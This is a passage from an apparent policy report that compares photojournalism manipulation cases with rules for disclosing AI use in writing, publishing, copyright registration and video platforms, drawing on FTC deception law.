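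Juries changed too. In its review of the first two contests under the new rules, World Press Photo (2017) thought juries were becoming stricter about colour. Exclusions for toning then fell from 16 to 4 in a single year, but there were 29 in 2024. Changes in juries, rules and processing fashions seem a more likely explanation than such large swings in photographers' honesty.

The entries that analysts check are also an unusual sample. In 2024 they reviewed 141 of the roughly 16,400 entries in the three categories subject to the check, and juries had chosen those 141 partly for their visual quality. If dramatic processing helps a picture through the early rounds, it will be more common in the late rounds than in the contest as a whole. But entrants know that a check is coming, which gives them a reason to be careful.

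An exclusion does not prove that a photographer meant to deceive anyone. In 2015 Lars Boering, then World Press Photo's managing director, told TIME that some photographers could not resist tidying up their pictures. A year later he said that many of those excluded had apologised, and that some had sent versions intended for gallery shows, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* (2016). But Michele McNally of the New York Times, who chaired the 2015 jury, recalled seeing photographers add or remove elements and concluding, "They're trying to deceive us here". British Journal of Photography's *World Press Photo head Lars Boering on introducing stringent new Ethics Code* (2016) quotes her remarks.

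Both may be right about different entries. But the organisation's argument for good faith is weak. It reasoned that photographers who removed only tiny details could not have meant to mislead the jury about a picture's meaning, and that they showed openness by readily sending their originals. But a photographer who clones out a shadow still wants viewers to believe there was no shadow, and sending the original is little evidence of openness when refusing means elimination.

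The contest's figures also don't measure how often altered pictures reach newspapers. The National Press Photographers Association asked in 2015 whether photographers were altering their work every day or only for competitions. Some had evidently prepared special versions for the contest, so the rate in daily news could be much lower.

### Dismissals and withdrawn pictures

In March 2003 Brian Walski, a staff photographer for the Los Angeles Times, merged two frames he had taken moments apart near Basra, Iraq. The composite combined the better gesture from a British soldier directing civilians with the better view of a man carrying a child. The Times ran it on its front page. The Hartford Courant printed it too, and the Times dismissed Walski after a Courant employee noticed that some people in the background appeared twice.

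Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer for Reuters, cloned extra smoke into a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike in August 2006. Bloggers spotted the repeating pattern. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove dust marks. Reuters stopped using him. It then found a second picture in which he had multiplied the flares falling from an Israeli jet, and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from its archive.

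The following year Allan Detrich of the Toledo Blade, a newspaper in Ohio, photographed college baseball players kneeling in memory of teammates who had died in a bus crash. He edited out the legs of someone standing behind a banner. Other newspapers had pictures from nearly the same angle that showed the legs. Detrich said he had edited the picture for himself and sent it by mistake, but he resigned. The Blade found that he had altered 79 of the 947 photographs he had submitted that year.

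Freelance photographer Narciso Contreras had shared a Pulitzer Prize for the Associated Press's coverage of the Syrian war. Before anyone caught him, he told AP that he had cloned a colleague's video camera out of the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter. AP reviewed nearly 500 of his other photographs and found nothing wrong with them, but in January 2014 it cut ties with him and removed his pictures from its public archive.

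In March 2024 the agencies applied the same standard to a picture that none of their photographers had taken. Kensington Palace released a family portrait of the Princess of Wales with her children while rumours were circulating about her health after an operation. Within hours AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images told their customers to stop using it because of signs of editing, including a misaligned sleeve on her daughter's cardigan. The princess apologised the next day and said she occasionally experimented with editing, like many amateur photographers. The palace did not release the unedited picture.

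Some of these edits could mislead readers much more than others. The extra smoke over Beirut made an air strike look more destructive. Walski's composite joined two real moments into one that never happened. Removing the legs didn't change what readers learned about the grieving players. Removing the video camera is harder to judge than it first seems, because the camera would have shown viewers that someone else was filming the fighter. The edits to the royal portrait were apparently cosmetic, but many people were looking at it for evidence that the princess was well.

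### The argument over harmless edits

The main argument for punishing all such edits is that editors cannot reliably tell the harmless ones from the rest. An editor on a deadline, often in another country, did not see the scene. If the rule allowed deletions that changed nothing important, the editor would have to take the photographer's word for what was important. A ban on all deletions avoids this because anyone with the original can see whether something is missing.

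Readers also trust news photographs as a category. A reader who learns that one photographer removed a pair of legs can't tell which other pictures were similarly altered, so photographers who never altered anything lose some trust too. Boering made a related point when he defended the contest's exclusions, which he said punished changes that were "materially small, but ethically significant". He argued that even tidying up pictures is unacceptable if they are to serve as documents and evidence.

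This is plausible, though in explaining why manipulation matters, the organisation asserts the effect on audience trust without measuring it. Another common defence is that a small edit may be a sign of larger ones. The newsroom cases give this mixed support. The Blade found dozens more altered pictures by Detrich and Reuters found a second by Hajj, but AP found no others by Contreras.

Critics can fairly object that the penalties bear little relation to how much a picture deceives. The same codes let a photographer darken a sky until an ordinary afternoon looks ominous, as long as no detail disappears. AP's response to Contreras also took hundreds of genuine war pictures out of circulation because he had altered one, and it gave other photographers who had altered a picture a strong reason not to admit it.

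Punishing trivial edits harshly can also mislead the public. iMediaEthics reported the 2015 exclusions under a headline that called the entries "faked", though the organisers described mostly careless clean-up. Readers could easily have concluded that a fifth of the best news photographs were fabricated.

The argument for a strict rule is stronger than the argument for a uniform penalty. An organisation can treat every deletion as a breach, so that it doesn't have to judge how misleading each one was, and still consider harm and repetition when it sets the penalty. The contest comes closer to this than AP did with Contreras, because a photographer loses that year's chance of a prize for a first breach and is banned only for a second. Newsrooms could answer that they catch so few edits that a mild penalty would deter nobody, but that reasoning supports severe penalties more for photographers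 who hide their edits than for those who confess.

### Teaching the rules by example

In 2015 photographers knew that a fifth of the finalists had failed the check, but not what most of them had done. Jim Colton, a former chair of the contest, complained about this in an open letter in L'Œil de la Photographie (2015). He praised the organisers for taking a stand, but thought they had done photographers a disservice by excluding entries without showing examples, because future entrants could not know what toning was acceptable. He also pointed out that the same jury had given a prize to a series of pictures that, to his eye, looked nothing like reality.

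Colton was right about toning in particular, since even the photo editors Campbell consulted could not say where it became excessive. Darkening part of a photograph, known as burning, can also hide things in it. PhotoShelter's *World Press Photo Eliminates 20 Percent of Images for Manipulation* (2015) attributes even Stepan Rudik's 2010 disqualification to burning that made a foot in the background disappear.

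Boering later conceded that the criteria and guidance had not been clear enough. For the 2016 contest, the organisation rewrote its rules and released videos showing acceptable and unacceptable edits. The videos demonstrate the kinds of change that had led to exclusions, but use other photographs to avoid exposing the people who broke the rules. The jury also watched the videos before voting on toning.

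The videos had 23,569 views by the time of the 2016 report, but the results were mixed. Cloning exclusions fell from 12 to 7 even though analysts checked more entries, then rose to 14 and 20 in the next two contests. Several entrants excluded in 2016 had removed almost exactly the things that the video warned against, such as marks on a body or spots of reflected light. Toning exclusions rose in the first year, perhaps because the jury now had a clearer standard. The examples made the contest's decisions easier to predict, which was Colton's main request, but some entrants still broke the rules.

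The examples were not the excluded pictures, so outsiders still couldn't judge whether the jury had been fair in any particular case. The National Press Photographers Association wanted the photographers to come forward, say what they had changed, and either defend it or admit the mistake. That would have produced something like case law, but it would also have hurt the reputations of the photographers, many of whom had only tidied up a background.

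### A false location

In his letter, Colton also attacked a prizewinning story by the Italian photographer Giovanni Troilo, which presented the Belgian city of Charleroi as "The Dark Heart of Europe". Colton thought several of the pictures looked staged, especially a dramatically lit one of Troilo's cousin having sex in a car. World Press Photo looked into the complaints and at first let the prize stand.

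World Press Photo withdrew the prize in March 2015 for a different reason. Troilo had taken one picture, of a painter working with live models, in Molenbeek, part of Brussels. In their official statement, quoted in British Journal of Photography's *World Press withdraws more images* (2015), the organisers called this falsified information and a breach of the entry rules. The magazine reported that they had disqualified the story for being set up, but the statement mentions only the location.

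Comparing pixels could not have caught this, because Troilo's file could match his entry perfectly and still come from the wrong city. The deception was in the text, as in the test case of a genuine photograph with a false caption. It mattered more than a missing shadow would have, because the whole story was about what Charleroi was like.

The World Press Photo contest now has an external team check the winners' captions, including the place, the date and the names of the people shown. Checking captions is slower than comparing two files, and some questions have no clear answer. In 2017 several people accused Hossein Fatemi, who had won second prize for a story about Iran, of staging pictures. No camera file could show whether he had told his subjects what to do. World Press Photo hired Santiago Lyon to investigate, and Lyon interviewed five people with direct knowledge of how the disputed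 photographs were made. The panel that reviewed his findings decided they did not conclusively support the accusations, and Fatemi kept the award.

### The conditions that made enforcement possible

The contest can enforce its rule on content because analysts can usually compare an entry with the original file, so they do not have to guess whether it was edited or ask the photographer. AI-written text may have no equivalent of that original file. Even in photography, the comparison can show only changes made after the camera recorded the scene.

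Enforcement also relied on a few gatekeepers. A news photographer needed an agency or a newspaper to reach a large audience, and the people who ran them largely shared the same standards and often worked together. World Press Photo's 2027 jury, for instance, has chairs from Reuters, AP and Getty Images. When those three agencies and Agence France-Presse withdrew the royal portrait, they cut off much of its supply to the world's newsrooms, though not to social media.

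The photographers had careers to lose. World Press Photo accepts only professionals, who must prove their status with a press card, published work or something similar. Walski and Contreras both relied on their reputations for a living. A photographer with an established reputation has reason not to edit out a stray pair of legs, even if the edit is unlikely to be discovered.

The Princess of Wales did not depend on photography for a living, but the agencies could still withdraw her picture, and Agence France-Presse said it no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source. The agencies had no original from the palace to examine, so they could not establish exactly what she had changed.

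## Thresholds based on how the work was made

Newspapers applied a process test when they banned deletions from news photographs. Most current AI disclosure rules are also based on process, but they differ on which part of it matters. The simplest rules require disclosure of any AI use. Others depend on which tools the maker used or how much of the finished work came from AI. Publishers tend to divide AI use by function, so that correcting a text counts as assistance and composing one counts as generation.

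### Any use at all

Under a rule that covers any AI use, the maker does not have to judge whether the AI's part was large or important. Meta tried something close to this in May 2024, when it began labelling synthetic content "Made with AI", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied. Meta had not seen the pictures being made, so it relied on signals such as the provenance records in the files.

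Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Slashdot's *Meta Is Tagging Real Photos As 'Made With AI,' Says Photographers* mentions a picture of the Kolkata Knight Riders, an Indian cricket team, winning a tournament. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on one of his pictures and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. Digital Camera World's *Photographers are on the war path as Instagram labels tiny edits* reported that minor Photoshop edits could trigger the label. The photographers argued that a picture should not be labeled just because someone edited it with a tool.

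Meta applied the "Made with AI" label when an AI tool had been used in the editing, but the wording describes how a picture was created. Someone who saw it on the cricket photograph could reasonably conclude that the celebration never happened.

Meta then kept the low threshold but changed the label to the vaguer "AI info". In a statement quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta updates labels for AI-generated images after photographers’ complaints*, Meta explained that the old wording "wasn't always aligned with people's expectations". The new label covers content made or edited with AI tools, so it is accurate on both a retouched photograph and an invented one, but viewers cannot tell from it which they are seeing.

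### Lists of tools

A rule can instead name the tools that require disclosure, or those that are exempt. World Press Photo does this for photographs, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computer science society that publishes journals and conference papers, used to do it for text. ACM's *Policy on Authorship* (2023) required authors to fully disclose any content they created with generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. It exempted translation systems and basic word processors that correct spelling and grammar or suggest replacement text. ACM expected the line between generative AI and products such as Word or Grammarly to blur, and promised to update the policy when that happened.

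By June 2026 ACM had stopped trying to make that distinction. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new ACM policy, which no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing. ACM still applies a process test to the research itself, so authors must describe in detail any AI use in tasks such as designing experiments, writing code, analysing data or making figures that bear on the conclusions.

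The journal publisher Elsevier still distinguishes between tools. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts the spelling and grammar checkers built into word processors, as well as specialist technology that disabled authors use only for accessibility. Authors can use a reference manager without mentioning it if they leave its generative AI option off, but they must declare it if they use that option to select or edit references.

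A list of programs is easier to follow than a rule about "substantial" use because authors usually know which programs they opened. But they may not know what a program does internally. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of an ACM conference, points out that code editors, spreadsheets, plotting tools, search engines and PDF readers may all rely on AI. Its author advocates automating research and has an interest in lighter rules, but the observation is hard to dispute. The New York Times had the same concern when it warned its freelancers against using Photoshop 2027.

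### Measuring AI's share of a text

A few rules consider how much AI contributed. Asiacrypt's *Policy on use of AI tools by authors*, written for a cryptography conference, says that authors who generate only phrases or sentences need no more than a footnote in the relevant section and a general disclaimer in the acknowledgements. The policy sensibly describes the amount in words. A percentage would look more objective than a list of tools and would not go out of date with each new product, but it would depend on what one counted.

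Suppose a writer asks a model for help with a 1,000-word article. The model proposes the main argument and three of the four supporting points, and the writer thinks of the fourth. The writer then drafts the whole article alone. During revision, the model makes 90 small changes and the writer makes 60. The model wrote 150 of the words in the finished article.

| Unit | From the model | Total | Model's share |
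|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the finished text | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Edits to the draft | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| Main ideas | 4 | 5 | 80% |

A 50% threshold would require disclosure if the rule counted edits or ideas, but not if it counted words. Counting words does not always give the model the lowest share. If the writer had supplied all five ideas, let the model draft the article and then replaced 300 of its words, the model would have contributed 70% of the words and none of the ideas or edits.

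Each count also depends on arbitrary choices. If the software recorded the model's 90 changes as 30 rewritten sentences, the model's share of the edits would fall from 60% to 33% (30 out of a new total of 90) without any change to the text. A word count leaves out paragraphs that the model moved and pages that it cut. Two careful readers might disagree about whether the article contains five main ideas. Averaging the three counts would not help, because someone would first have to decide how much weight to give words, edits and ideas.

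Food law uses percentages to decide when genetic modification must be disclosed. In the European Union, a food needs a label if genetically modified material makes up more than 0.9% of any ingredient. The United States allows up to 5% of each ingredient without a label. Laboratories can estimate these shares by comparing the number of copies of a modified DNA sequence with the number of copies of a sequence found in every plant of the species. Two laboratories that test the same sack of maize should get similar results. A sentence that a model wrote and a person revised contains no equivalent of the modified DNA, so the model's share can't be measured this way.

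These percentages also have a narrower purpose than a share of AI text would have, because they only allow for accidental mixing, for instance in a grain silo that several farms use. A European producer who adds a modified ingredient on purpose must label it, however small the amount. The law is therefore closer to an any-use rule with an allowance for contamination. Measurement sometimes fails even in food. Highly refined oil from modified soya contains almost no DNA, but the European Union still requires a label, so inspectors have to rely on suppliers' records.

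### More than de minimis

American copyright protects only what people create, so the US Copyright Office needs to know which parts of a work came from a machine. Its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) tells applicants to exclude from their claim any AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis", a legal phrase that means more than trivial and does not refer to a percentage.

Officials explained the phrase at a public webinar, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). Applicants must disclose AI material that, taken on its own, would be creative enough for copyright if a person had made it. When a participant asked for an exact threshold, Robert Kasunic, the official in charge of registration policy, replied that there was "no numeric rule" for words, pixels or musical notes.

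The officials' invented examples are more useful than the definition:

- An author of a rhyming children's book gets stuck six or seven times and has AI write two lines each time. He must disclose them.
- An artist draws a car and a deer, and AI adds the forest behind them. She must disclose the forest, but not AI sharpening or a change of background colour.
- A film editor cleans mud off an actress's costume in one frame and has AI repeat the edit in the others. The producers need not disclose it.
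- A novelist uses AI to suggest plot points, names and dialogue, then writes the book without including any of the AI's text. She need not disclose it.

A dozen rhyming lines generated by AI can thus require disclosure when an entire plot does not. This makes sense in copyright law, which protects expression but not ideas, though it would be odd if the purpose were to tell readers how much the author relied on AI. The Copyright Office accepts a description as brief as "Some text generated by AI" because the statement only has to alert courts and the public that the registration does not cover everything.

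The threshold seems to produce few disclosures. In June 2023 the Copyright Office knew of fewer than 100 claims involving generative AI. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Office had registered more than 6,000 works that combined human and AI material. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, so these works make up roughly 0.4% of three years' applications. That share is so low that some applicants are probably not disclosing what they should, even though much AI use falls below the threshold and people who register copyrights may use AI less than others do.

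### Correcting and composing

Publishers' rules most often depend on what the AI did to the text. Elsevier requires no declaration for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but requires one when a tool makes "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization". Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains on Elsevier's behalf that readers should be able to see where AI played a meaningful role. According to AI Usage Cards' *Do I Need to Disclose AI Usage in My Paper?*, Sage exempts tools that suggest corrections and improvements to text the authors wrote themselves. The EU's AI Act also exempts standard editing.

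Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which apply to self-published books, require disclosure of AI-generated text, images and translations. Content counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created "the actual content", even if the author edited it substantially afterwards. If the author created the content and used AI to edit, refine or otherwise improve it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and does not require disclosure.

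Amazon's rule, then, depends on who wrote the first version. Authors nearly always know that, and they don't have to decide whether an edit was substantive. But under this rule the order of work can matter more than the result. If one author writes a rough chapter and has a model rewrite every sentence, and another has a model draft a chapter and rewrites every sentence by hand, only the second has to tell Amazon, although the first author's chapter contains more of the model's prose. Elsevier's rule would cover both. That fits better with the experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which people saw more need for disclosure when a writer used the AI's words with little editing.

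Amazon's rule also helps readers less than its wording suggests. Authors disclose AI-generated content to Amazon, which did not plan to identify the books publicly when it introduced the distinction in 2023, according to GeekWire's *Amazon distinguishes between AI-generated and assisted content in new policy*.

The rules differ most clearly on translation. Amazon counts it as generation, and Elsevier requires authors to disclose it. But ACM's 2023 policy exempted it, and The Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* groups it with spelling correction as a limited tool that acts on existing content. A translation takes its facts and argument from the original, which supports an exemption, but the model chooses nearly every word that the new audience reads, and a mistake can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Publishing already treats human translation as a contribution worth naming,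 and Amazon requires translated books to credit the translator. Few readers can check a translation against the original, so the case for disclosure seems stronger.

The rules also differ on whether people should disclose AI's help with ideas. Amazon does not ask authors to disclose brainstorming with AI if they then write the text themselves. eCampus News' *Citing the machine*, a guide for teachers, recommends that students add a disclosure statement when AI helps them brainstorm, and cite the AI as a source when its ideas, analysis or prose appear in the finished work. It exempts only mechanical tasks such as spellchecking. The rules probably differ because teachers are marking students' thinking, while Amazon is selling a text.

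*Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, a preprint about the policies of Sage and two American psychology associations, criticises the distinction between "assistive" and "generative" AI. It argues that the policies rest on oversimplified claims about language models, often tied to particular ways of deploying them. The criticism is strongest against rules that sort products into the two categories, because the same chatbot can fix a comma or write a chapter. A rule that classifies each use can avoid this problem, but it must still handle mixed cases. The Programming Journal, for example, contrasts tools that act on existing content with models that create content "from scratch using only a prompt", but a model that turns a writer's notes into a draft fits neither description exactly.

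### Degrees of involvement

A rule can also have makers state how far AI was involved, instead of setting one threshold for everybody. Weekly (2026) proposed this for web pages in January 2026. Authors would add a label to the page's code, and different parts of a page could have different labels, so that a human-written article could sit beside an AI-generated sidebar. Search Engine Journal gives the meaning of each value:

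- "none": no AI involvement;
- "ai-assisted": a person wrote the content, and AI edited or refined it;
- "ai-generated": AI produced the content, with human prompting, review or both;
- "autonomous": AI produced the content without human oversight.

A fifth value, "mixed", describes a whole page whose sections differ. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts a volunteer group working on the idea, but hosting does not imply endorsement (W3C, *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*). The group first met publicly in May 2026 and was still discussing the levels in June.

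The proposal's main attraction is that readers could choose their own threshold. One person's browser might flag only pages that nobody had checked, while another's might flag every page except those labelled "none".

But makers would have to apply three thresholds correctly instead of one. Whether AI was used at all separates "none" from "ai-assisted", what the AI did separates "ai-assisted" from "ai-generated", and whether a human oversaw it separates "ai-generated" from "autonomous". An author whose spellchecker uses AI could not truthfully choose "none". Someone who takes a thesis from a model but writes every word of the article has no accurate option, because AI was involved but did not edit or produce the text. And if prompting alone is enough for "ai-generated", that label covers both a page that an expert checked line by line and one whose publisher wrote a prompt and never read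 the result.

### The case for caring about process

A process test can require disclosure even when the finished work would be the same without AI, so its supporters need to explain why the process matters. The most developed defence comes from consumer law. In *Preferences for Processes*, Kysar (2004) argued that buyers can legitimately care how a product was made even if the method leaves no trace in it. His examples include the treatment of workers, harm to the environment and genetic modification. He criticised courts, regulators and trade negotiators for drawing a "far too thin and formalistic" distinction between information about a product's own qualities, which they accepted as a reason for regulation, and information about its production, which they tended to dismiss.

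Kysar was not writing about AI, but his defence can support an argument for disclosing it:

1. People may reasonably care whether AI had a part in making something.
2. They cannot find out by examining it.
3. The maker can tell them cheaply.
4. Therefore the maker should tell them.

The first premise is true of some uses of AI. People who believe that AI companies took artists' work without permission, or that AI pictures put illustrators out of work, have a reason to avoid those pictures that is similar to the reason for not buying clothes made in a sweatshop. Other readers value a poem partly because a person meant it. Neither reason seems to apply to a corrected comma, although somebody who objects to how companies trained their models could object to a grammar tool built on one of them just as much as to a generated novel. The amount of AI used doesn't matter to that person, so only a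 rule that requires disclosing any use would be enough.

It is hard to find out how many people hold such preferences strongly. Kysar notes that the problem is circular, because what consumers appear to want depends partly on the information the law gives them. Buyers cannot avoid AI-written books if no shop labels them, so their purchases do not prove indifference. Once labels exist, they may themselves suggest that there is something to worry about. This weakens arguments from sales figures on both sides.

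The second premise mostly holds for text. A reader usually cannot tell whether a model or a human editor polished a paragraph, and the word counts that Holzwarth and colleagues used cannot show which of them polished a particular paper. Some makers cannot tell whether AI was involved either, because the AI features they use are hidden, and this casts doubt on the third premise.

The third premise, that disclosure takes little effort, depends on how much readers need to know. In Elsevier's two-sentence template, authors name the tool and their reason for using it, then say that they reviewed the result and take responsibility for it. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* objects, as Hosseini and colleagues did, that readers learn very little from general notes. For research that AI agents largely carry out, the post calls for records of the prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded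 results. Those records would tell readers much more, but providing them would take considerable effort.

The choice is less stark for ordinary writing. AI Usage Cards offers a sample statement that names the sections in which a model suggested edits, says that the authors checked each suggestion, and adds that they did not use AI for the analysis. Authors could write this in a few minutes if they had kept notes, and Elsevier advises them to save prompts and outputs and keep evidence of how they edited the text. The blog post is itself a small counterexample to its argument. It ends by disclosing that AI wrote most of it in about an hour, from a detailed prompt and attached papers. That disclosure took its author almost no effort, and it is useful to anyone weighing a case for letting AI write.

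Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a limit on which preferences count. Readers might also like to know whether a human editor rewrote half the sentences, but few publications tell them. In a 1996 case that Kysar discusses, an American appeals court set such a limit when it blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The court held that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel companies to speak. The decision restricts only governments, so a journal or a shop can still set stricter terms for the people who use it.

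A voluntary "made without AI" label could also satisfy preferences about process. Kysar mentions the "Union Label", which American buyers once looked for on goods from unionised workshops. Makers who met the condition advertised it, and the others did not have to say anything. A "made without AI" label would likewise put the effort on the people who gain from it, and it would suit a market in which most work involves some AI. But dishonest makers would want the label too, so somebody would have to check it.

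The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest when AI composed the content, because more people have a reason to care and the maker certainly knows that AI wrote it. The argument is much weaker when AI only made corrections.

### The seven cases

The table shows how an any-use rule and three existing rules apply to the seven test cases. The report counts as a journal article under Elsevier's rule and as a book under Amazon's.

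| Case | Any use | Elsevier | Amazon KDP | U.S. Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects grammar | Disclose | No | No | No |
| 2. AI translates | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Cannot register the translation |
| 3. AI drafts from notes, writer rewrites | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose any AI text that remains |
| 4. AI writes, person skims | Disclose | Not allowed | Disclose | Cannot register |
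| 5. AI supplies the thesis | Disclose | Probably disclose | No | No |
| 6. AI reduces noise in a photograph | Disclose | Not allowed for research images | No | Probably no |
| 7. Genuine photograph, false caption | No | No | No | No |

None of the three existing rules requires disclosure for grammar correction. All three treat translation as more than a correction, although ACM's current policy would let an author use AI for it without disclosing it.

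Amazon treats a draft that a writer reworked sentence by sentence the same as a report that someone only skimmed, because a model produced the first version of both. The writer, however, had many more chances to catch an invented fact. Elsevier distinguishes the two cases, but only because it also requires authors to review AI output carefully and contribute their own thinking.

Policies differ most on a thesis supplied by AI. Amazon and the Copyright Office require no disclosure. Elsevier lists generating ideas among the uses of AI in preparing a manuscript, so an author would probably have to declare it. Under the eCampus News guide, a student would have to cite the AI as a source. A reader who wants to know whose argument the report makes would learn more from that citation than from any disclosure about the wording.

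Light noise reduction resembles the sharpening that the Copyright Office considers trivial, though World Press Photo has excluded entries for heavy noise reduction. Elsevier is stricter with photographs that serve as research data, such as microscope images, and does not let authors use AI even to adjust brightness or contrast.

None of these rules requires a disclosure for the genuine photograph with the false caption, because no AI was used. This is the only one of the seven cases in which the published work is certain to include a false statement.

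## Thresholds based on whether the result misleads

No process rule covered the photograph with the false caption, because nobody had used AI on it. Under an outcome test, the maker of a work must disclose AI's part in it only if the work would otherwise mislead its audience.

A work can mislead people in several ways. Suppose a town council publishes a report on a planned bypass. If the report gives the number of residents who answered a survey as 400 when only 40 did, it contains a false statement. If it gives the share of surveyed residents who opposed the road as 75% but omits that the survey covered only four people, the figure is true but readers get a false idea of local opinion. The report might also omit who ran the survey. If readers assume that council staff ran it when the construction company did, the omission leaves their mistake uncorrected.

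AI could contribute to any of these problems. A model might invent the 400 replies, but readers would not learn that the number was wrong from a note that AI helped write the report. Disclosing AI use can correct a false belief only if the belief is about AI's part in the work, so the hardest questions for an outcome test are about cases where nothing is said about AI use.

### The FTC's definition of deception

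American consumer law has a detailed version of the outcome test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive selling, summarised its past decisions in a letter to Congress. In this *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
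3. The statement, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct.

The FTC does not have to prove that a practice fooled anyone. It judges the overall impression, so a seller can deceive people even if every sentence is true. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

Under the reasonable-consumer condition, sellers don't have to answer for every misunderstanding. An American baker who sells Danish pastry doesn't deceive the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to meet the condition. If a seller aims at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. By that standard, an AI-written summary of a drug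 trial might mislead patients who take its confident tone as a sign of expertise, but not doctors who know how the publisher produces it.

The FTC takes people's preferences as given, justified or not, when it judges what is material. If it needs evidence that people prefer a feature, it accepts a reliable survey, credible testimony or the fact that people pay more for a product with that feature. For instance, if buyers paid more for hand-drawn children's books than for comparable AI-drawn ones, that would be evidence that the method matters to them.

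Sellers do not have to reveal everything that buyers would find useful. The FTC rejected a proposed requirement for nutrition disclosures, reasoning that whether an advertisement needed one would depend on what it claimed about nutrition. Two cases from the 1970s show how the FTC decides whether silence is deceptive. In the first, Peacock Buick had sold nearly new used cars without revealing how previous users had treated them. The FTC held that this could mislead buyers, because some people who pay close to the list price will assume that the car has not been used in a way that seriously reduces its value. In the second, FTC lawyers argued that buyers would assume unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska were handmade by Alaska Natives. The FTC dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this.

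Whether an AI-written article is more like the used car or the craft goods depends on what its readers assume and care about, which someone has to find out. Silence misleads readers who assume that a person wrote the article and care about that, but not readers who have no particular belief about who wrote it, even if some of them would be interested to know.

The standard applies to selling. The FTC (2016) restated it in a policy on deceptively formatted advertisements and limited that policy to commercial speech. A news organisation or scientific journal that used the standard to set a disclosure threshold would be doing so voluntarily.

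### What YouTube and TikTok require

The big video platforms' disclosure rules for realistic pictures and sound depend roughly on whether the result could mislead viewers. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened, such as a tornado moving towards a real city. Creators need not disclose unrealistic content, such as someone riding a unicorn, or minor edits, which YouTube defines as mainly aesthetic changes that could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened".

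TikTok requires a label on AI content that shows realistic-looking people or scenes, according to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026). That guide dates from November 2026, after the 24 September date TikTok had set for its new community guidelines (Too Long Didn't Read, *Community Guidelines*, 2026).

| Content | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI scene that never happened | Disclose | Disclose |
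| AI changes what a real person says | Disclose | Disclose |
| AI clone of a real person's voice | Disclose, but not for voiceovers or dubs in the creator's own voice | Disclose |
| AI removes an object from real footage | Disclose if it could mislead viewers about what happened | Disclose if it misleads viewers |
| Colour correction, beauty or makeup filters | No | No |
| AI-written script | No | No |

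Both platforms use realism as a stand-in for the risk of deception. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that its labelling rule doesn't cover cartoon-style AI content. Creators can judge realism fairly easily, but it doesn't always match the risk of deception. A cartoon with invented crime statistics can mislead people, while a realistic video of Julius Caesar ordering a pizza probably won't. TikTok had trouble deciding where to draw the line, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. By November 2025, creators and TikTok's own systems had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos, according to TikTok (2025).

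Because scripts are exempt, a presenter can read out an AI-written history of a war, including battles that the model invented, without having to disclose the AI use. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, which introduced the rule, groups scripts with content ideas and automatic captions as uses of AI for "productivity". The rule mainly helps viewers judge whether footage is real, but does little to show whether the narration is reliable.

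Some of YouTube's exemptions could let misleading edits go undisclosed in certain videos. A beauty filter makes no difference to a cooking lesson, but in a review of a skin cream it could hide how well the cream works. YouTube lists beauty filters as minor edits without mentioning such cases, though its definition of a minor edit arguably excludes them. YouTube also exempts AI upscaling, which World Press Photo bans. A test based on whether the result misleads can explain this difference, because contest juries treat the detail in a photograph as a record of what was there, while most YouTube viewers don't treat the detail in a video that way.

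YouTube also requires disclosure of AI-generated music if the music is the main focus of the video. A song does not usually depict an event, so this part of the rule seems to serve listeners who care how music is made.

YouTube's rule used to come closer to judging only whether the result misleads. An earlier version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* covered realistic fakes made with any editing tool. MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* compares the old upload form, which mentioned "AI or other tools", with a new one that asks creators about their use of AI. TikTok's policy still covers significant edits made without AI, according to Rodrigue. That is more consistent, since a faked confession misleads viewers just as much if an editor spliced it by hand.

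### The argument for judging the result

The argument for an outcome test is that disclosure exists to prevent false beliefs, and the use of AI seldom causes one by itself. Under this test, makers should disclose AI use only if the finished work would mislead people without the disclosure. Most biomedical papers would then need no notice about AI-polished prose, and people might pay more attention to the notices that remained.

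But disclosure has purposes other than preventing false beliefs. For example, some people want to buy only from publishers that pay illustrators. If publishers don't have to disclose AI use when a book deceives nobody, these buyers can do so only if those publishers advertise that they pay illustrators.

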